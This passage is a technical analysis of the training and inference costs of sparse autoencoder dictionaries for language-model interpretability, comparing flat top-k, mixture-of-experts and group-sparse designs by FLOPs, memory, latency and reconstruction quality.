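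The encoder in Muchane and colleagues' hierarchical autoencoder scores every top-level atom, so the training time they reported is little help in estimating the training time of an autoencoder whose router skips most of the dictionary.

Kurochkin and colleagues timed full training steps, forward and backward, for a flat top-k autoencoder and their Kronecker-factorized one on the same hardware and batch size. Step time grew more slowly with d for the factorized version. Its encoder sends every activation through the same, smaller dense product, so it needs no routing, sorting, padding or all-to-all traffic. More of its FLOP reduction should therefore turn into saved time than a routed encoder's would.

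Group-sparse encoders also avoid dispatch. Fel and colleagues use one linear encoder for all groups, so a GPU can run it as a single large matrix product, as it does a flat encoder. With the same total number of atoms, the two encoders should take nearly the same time to encode a batch, but no direct timing comparison seems to be available.

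## Costs at frontier width compared with a flat top-k autoencoder

Templeton and colleagues thought even their dictionary of 34 million atoms was quite likely orders of magnitude too small to cover every concept in Claude 3 Sonnet. They expected that finding every concept, in every layer, would take much more compute than training the language model, and they suggested a mixture of experts as one way to reduce it. No one seems to have published a mixture as wide as their dictionary, so the costs of routed and grouped dictionaries at this scale are calculated rather than measured.

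### Published dictionary sizes

The two widest dictionaries for a single layer date from 2024. Gao and colleagues trained a flat top-k autoencoder with 16 million atoms on GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder with an ℓ1 penalty and 33,554,432 atoms on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the atoms in the Claude dictionary were dead at the end of training, compared with 7% in the GPT-4 dictionary, so the GPT-4 dictionary had more working atoms (about 15 million, compared with 12 million).

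*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million atoms on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to the same total. But those atoms are spread across all the model's layers and each reads only one layer, so an activation is encoded only by its own layer's share. In the 10-million-atom version for an 18-layer research model, that share was about 590,000 atoms.

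Other recent dictionaries are narrower. The autoencoder for GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million atoms. McDougall and colleagues released dictionaries of up to about 1 million atoms for four layers of each Gemma 3 model, and cross-layer transcoders of up to 512,000 for the two smallest models. But *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the 262,000-atom versions to most people looking for atoms for particular behaviours. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models with 32,000 to 128,000 atoms per layer, and *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes dictionaries of 1,048,576 atoms for three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

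| Year | Language model | Largest dictionary (atoms) | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | flat top-k |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | flat, ReLU with ℓ1 penalty |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million over all layers | cross-layer transcoder |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.1 million | flat top-k |
| 2025 | Gemma 3 | 1 million | flat, learned thresholds |
| 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 million | flat top-k |
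| 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 128,000 | flat top-k |

All of these encoders score every atom available to an activation. Qwen3-30B-A3B is itself a mixture of experts, but its autoencoder is flat. The widest Switch autoencoder in Mudide and colleagues' main comparisons had 196,608 atoms and was trained on GPT-2 small. Their autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, the largest language model they tested, had 65,536 atoms. The largest group-sparse dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained had 131,072 atoms.

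### Disclosed training costs

Gao and colleagues trained the GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens and divided it 512 ways. Pipeline parallelism and fully sharded data parallelism, two common methods for dividing a large network, don't suit an autoencoder because it has so few layers. The team used tensor sharding instead, with very large batches to reduce the overhead. They did not have enough compute to train the dictionary to convergence. When they substituted its reconstructions into GPT-4, the language model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

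The GPT-4o dictionary is about an eighth as wide, but it trained on 136 billion tokens, 3.4 times as many. These figures imply that its encoder computed about 43% as many atom scores over the whole run.

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train cross-layer transcoders for two open models. A transcoder with 2 million atoms for Gemma 2 2B, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or about 210 hours on one H100 at half its peak rate. One with 5 million atoms for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 3,844 hours. They trained their largest transcoder, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 16 billion tokens.

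These estimates work out to about six FLOPs per weight per token, which is the cost when every product is dense. Most of a cross-layer transcoder's weights are in its decoder, so scoring the atoms takes only about 2.4% of the FLOPs in the Gemma 2 2B example. Sparse kernels, which Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented, could therefore save far more than a router could on its own.

Ameisen and colleagues divide the atoms among GPUs or similar chips. Each chip computes a partial reconstruction from its atoms, and the chips add their results before the backward pass. McDougall and colleagues use sparse kernels, so the FLOPs of their multi-layer models grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. They split the decoder weights across many devices and divide the batch as little as possible, to avoid exchanging large gradients. They also initialize the multi-layer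 models from trained single-layer ones, which shortens training.

Training many narrower dictionaries can also take a lot of compute. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that the original Gemma Scope suite used about 15% of the compute for training Gemma 2 9B. If training the model took six FLOPs per parameter for each of its 8 trillion tokens, the suite took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs. A single flat dictionary of 16.8 million atoms with d = 8,192, trained on 40 billion tokens without sparse kernels, would take about the same amount of compute.

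### A dictionary of 16.8 million atoms

The table compares designs for d = 8,192 and M = 2²⁴, or 16.8 million atoms. The mixtures have 4,096 experts of 4,096 atoms each. The last column counts weights, gradients and Adam's two running averages at four bytes per number. All values are calculated.

| Design | Total atoms | Rows scored | Encoder FLOPs per activation | Training memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
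| Flat top-k | 2²⁴ | 16,777,216 | 2.75 × 10¹¹ | 4.4 |
| 2²² groups of four | 2²⁴ | 16,777,216 | 2.75 × 10¹¹ | 4.4 |
| 2²⁴ groups of four | 2²⁶ | 67,108,864 | 1.10 × 10¹² | 17.6 |
| Mixture, one active expert | 2²⁴ | 8,192 | 1.34 × 10⁸ | 4.4 |
| Mixture, eight active experts | 2²⁴ | 36,864 | 6.04 × 10⁸ | 4.4 |

At equal width, grouping does not reduce the encoder's arithmetic or memory, and replacing each atom with a group of four quadruples both. With 4,096 experts, the mixture scores 2,048 times fewer rows than the flat encoder when one expert is active and 455 times fewer when eight are active. With eight active, about 11,600 experts would minimize scoring. The mixture would then score 724 times fewer rows than the flat encoder, but each expert would have only about 1,450 atoms.

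Every design with separate encoder and decoder weights needs at least 4.4 terabytes of memory at this width, which would fill 55 80-gigabyte H100s. A group-sparse design that shares weights between the encoder and decoder would need 2.2 terabytes. The router in the mixture-of-experts design adds only about half a gigabyte.

Storing pre-activations can double the flat autoencoder's memory use. For a batch of 131,072 activations, storing all the pre-activations at once would take another 4.4 terabytes at two bytes per number. The mixture's scores would take 2.1 gigabytes with one active expert and 9.7 gigabytes with eight. Routing therefore roughly halves memory use at this batch size, but saves much less if the flat autoencoder computes its pre-activations in chunks.

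Storing the weights also limits how many atoms a researcher can add with the saved arithmetic. A FLOP-matched mixture with eight experts, each as wide as the flat dictionary, would have 134 million atoms. It would do almost the same amount of scoring as the flat encoder but need about 35 terabytes of memory, or 440 H100s.

The mixture saves much less in training time than in scoring. With sparse kernels, training the flat dictionary on 40 billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²² FLOPs, or 6,200 H100-hours at half the peak rate. With k = 128 and one active expert, the mixture's FLOPs would take less than five H100-hours at the same rate. But Adam has to update all 275 billion weights at every step. Over the whole run, these updates alone take about 195 H100-hours at peak bandwidth with batches of 131,072 tokens, and about 3,100 with batches of 8,192.

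| Work in one step, T = 131,072 | Flat (H100-seconds) | Mixture, one active expert (H100-seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring and other products | 36.8 | 0.4 |
| Adam's update | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Total | 39.1 | 2.7 |

If the hardware runs at peak rates, the mixture's training step is about 14 times as fast as the flat autoencoder's, although the mixture scores only 1/2,048 as many rows. Each expert receives only 32 activations, so most of the mixture's 0.4 seconds is spent reading expert weights and writing their gradients. The estimate leaves out top-k selection, sorting and communication. Mudide and colleagues expect the design to work best on large clusters with one expert per GPU, but at this width 512 GPUs would each hold eight experts.

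### Comparison with the language model's own forward pass

Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models in *Qwen-Scope*, is a dense language model with 27 billion parameters, 64 layers and d = 5,120. At two FLOPs per parameter, its forward pass takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, excluding the attention scores. A flat encoder with 2²⁴ atoms at this width takes 1.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per token, so encoding one layer's activations would take about three times as much arithmetic as running the whole model. A mixture with 4,096 experts would add 0.16% to the FLOPs of the forward pass with one active expert and 0.7% with eight.

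Encoding with narrow dictionaries takes about as much computation as running the model only when a researcher uses many of them. The released dictionary for this model has 81,920 atoms per layer, and encoding one layer adds about 1.6% to the arithmetic of the forward pass. Encoding all 64 layers takes almost exactly as much arithmetic as the forward pass itself.

A flat encoder takes more compute relative to the language model when that model is a mixture of experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so its forward pass takes about 6 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token. The million-atom encoder in *SAE Interprets MoE* takes 4.3 × 10⁹, or about 70% as much, for one layer. Routing reduces the arithmetic in the language model's layers but not the activation width d, so the encoder still needs the same amount of compute.

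Training an autoencoder also requires activations, and routing inside the autoencoder doesn't make these faster to produce. Running Qwen3.5-27B up to its middle layer takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token. Training a flat dictionary of 2²⁴ atoms with sparse kernels takes about six times as much, so the encoder accounts for most of the total. With one active expert, the autoencoder accounts for only about 0.5% of the total, which falls about sevenfold.

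Researchers can store activations and reuse them to train several dictionaries. Forty billion activations from this model would take 410 terabytes at two bytes per number. For the original Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes, roughly 50 times as much.

A wider mixture would also need more training tokens. In Gao and colleagues' trend for GPT-4, the number of tokens grows as M^0.65, where M is the dictionary width, so a dictionary 100 times as wide would need about 20 times as many. Templeton and colleagues list learning rare concepts from less data as a separate problem from reducing the autoencoder's compute, and a router addresses only the compute.

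### Encoding activations one at a time

For the example dictionary with d = 8,192, the flat encoder's weights take up 275 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Reading them at one H100's memory bandwidth takes 82 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one activation takes only 0.28 milliseconds. A router and one expert together take up 134 megabytes, which takes 0.04 milliseconds to read at the same bandwidth. With eight active experts, the reading takes 0.18 milliseconds.

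A single H100 can't hold the flat encoder. Four could, and if each read a quarter of the weights in parallel, the encoding would take about 21 milliseconds. The mixture needs just as much storage, but most of that storage can be slower memory. A program could keep the router on one GPU and the experts in the host computer's memory, and copy over only the selected expert. At 64 gigabytes per second, a typical peak rate for that connection, copying one expert's encoder would take about a millisecond, compared with more than four seconds for the whole flat encoder.

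Encoding time matters most when a researcher monitors a model as it generates text. Generating one token with Qwen3.5-27B requires reading about 54 gigabytes of weights, which takes 16 milliseconds at one H100's bandwidth. A flat encoder of 2²⁴ atoms at the model's d of 5,120 would add 51 milliseconds, while a router with one active expert would add 0.025 milliseconds, plus a few microseconds for each kernel launch.

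A researcher who only needs to watch a few known atoms may not need either. In autoencoders with learned thresholds, such as those of McDougall and colleagues, whether an atom is active depends only on its own score, so a program can check 1,000 chosen atoms by reading 1,000 rows, fewer than the mixture reads. With top-k, the program also needs the other atoms' scores.

Batching narrows the gap between the designs at first. The flat encoder can process up to about 300 activations in nearly the same time as one, while a mixture has to read more experts as the batch grows. The table gives calculated encoding times for d = 8,192 at one H100's peak rates, assuming the router spreads activations randomly and evenly.

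| Activations in the batch | Flat (ms) | One active expert (ms) | Eight active experts (ms) | Speedup, one expert | Speedup, eight experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 2,048 | 455 |
| 64 | 82 | 1.3 | 9.7 | 64 | 8.5 |
| 300 | 83 | 5.8 | 36 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 8,192 | 2,277 | 71 | 82 | 32 | 28 |

The mixture's advantage over the flat encoder is smallest at a batch of around 300 activations. With eight active experts, a batch of that size uses about 44% of the dictionary. Beyond 300, the gap widens again because the flat encoder becomes compute-bound and its time grows in proportion to batch size, while the mixture's reading time can't exceed the 82 milliseconds it takes to read every expert. A service that monitors a few hundred conversations at once would gain the least from routing, especially with several active experts.

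### Adjusting for reconstruction quality

These savings assume equal width, and at equal width a Switch autoencoder reconstructs less accurately than a flat one. Mudide and colleagues compared the two on the residual stream (the running total of the layers' outputs) of Gemma 2 2B. The flat autoencoder left 3.9% of the variance unexplained, and a Switch autoencoder with eight experts left 4.5%, about 15% more.

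Reconstruction worsened more for the outputs of individual components than for the residual stream. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the unexplained variance rose from 15.4% to 19.7% for attention outputs and from 21.8% to 26.7% for feed-forward outputs. Cross-layer transcoders also reconstruct feed-forward outputs, so the residual-stream result may understate how much their reconstruction would worsen.

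Mudide and colleagues trained flat autoencoders and Switch autoencoders with 8 and 64 experts at a range of sizes on GPT-2 small, all with k = 32. They found that the gap in error between flat and Switch autoencoders of equal width shrank as the number of parameters grew, and they infer that it may be imperceptible in large-scale training.

That trend is for a fixed number of experts, so each expert grew with the dictionary. The example with 4,096 experts has a dictionary 256 times as wide as the Gemma test's, but each expert has half as many atoms (4,096 instead of 8,192). Because d also rises from 2,304 to 8,192, one expert's decoder directions could span at most half of the activation's dimensions, as in GPT-2 mixtures with 64 experts. Extrapolating to 4,096 experts therefore assumes that a wider dictionary helps even when its experts do not get wider.

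It also depends on an assumption about duplication, which rose with the number of experts in Mudide and colleagues' tests. If the share of copied atoms stayed at 10%, the top of their range, widening the dictionary by 11% would compensate. But if every expert needed its own atoms for the same 2,000 common concepts (an illustrative number), the share of atoms lost to copying would depend on the width of each expert.

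| Experts | Atoms per expert | Expert width divided by d | Saving in scoring, one active expert | Atoms lost to copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,097,152 | 256 | 8-fold | 0.1% |
| 64 | 262,144 | 32 | 64-fold | 0.8% |
| 256 | 65,536 | 8 | 255-fold | 3% |
| 1,024 | 16,384 | 2 | 964-fold | 12% |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.5 | 2,048-fold | 49% |

With 256 experts, each expert is eight times as wide as d, compared with 3.6 times in the Gemma test, and most of the arithmetic saving remains. That makes 256 a safer choice than 4,096, the number that minimizes scoring compute. Using 256 instead of 4,096 would add little to the training step time, because Adam's update takes longer than scoring with either number.

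If a mixture needs more atoms to match the flat dictionary's quality, the extra atoms mostly increase memory rather than arithmetic. With four times as many atoms, its weights, gradients and running averages would grow from 4.4 to 17.6 terabytes. At the best number of experts, the mixture would score only twice as many rows, or 16,384, which is 1,024 times fewer than the flat encoder scores.

A small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in width. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of flat autoencoders on GPT-4 as a function of M and k. At k = 64, the formula implies that a dictionary of 1.8 million atoms has only 15% more error than one of 16.8 million. If routing still raised the error by 15% at this width, the mixture would reconstruct only about as well as a flat dictionary one ninth as wide. It would score about 1/220 as many rows as that smaller dictionary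 but need nine times the memory. If the gap shrank to 3%, the mixture would be 1.7 times as wide as the equivalent flat dictionary. These estimates are rough because they apply a gap measured on Gemma to a formula fitted to GPT-4.

Reconstruction error may also be the wrong basis for comparison. Gao and colleagues point out that researchers train autoencoders to obtain the atoms, and that a wider dictionary can reach a lower error more easily. At the same error, a mixture with 16.8 million atoms might contain many rare concepts missing from a flat dictionary of 1.8 million, but no one has tested this at that width.

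Flat dictionaries may waste atoms too. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as a choice of how many atoms to give each concept. An atom for a rare concept reduces the error only on the few activations that contain that concept. If a common concept forms a curve or surface, each extra atom can cover a smaller piece of it and reduce the error slightly on many activations. A large dictionary may then use its extra atoms to divide the common concept more finely instead of learning rare ones.

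Which of these happens depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1 + α), and that the error on a concept with n atoms falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary width M. If β is smaller, it grows only as M^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary 256 times as wide would find only about 58 times as many concepts. In one of their simulations, a single common curved concept took up most of a dictionary of 100 million atoms, which found only 3 million concepts.

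Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. When they trained autoencoders on artificial shapes whose points varied in distance from the centre, the error stopped falling after a few atoms, so there was little reason to add more. If real concepts vary in the same way, the problem may not arise.

If real dictionaries do divide common concepts this way, using a router to score atoms with less compute would mostly let the dictionary add more pieces of concepts it already has. Groups would be more useful. In the simulated case, one group with enough dimensions to represent the curved concept could replace about 97 million atoms, saving both arithmetic and memory.
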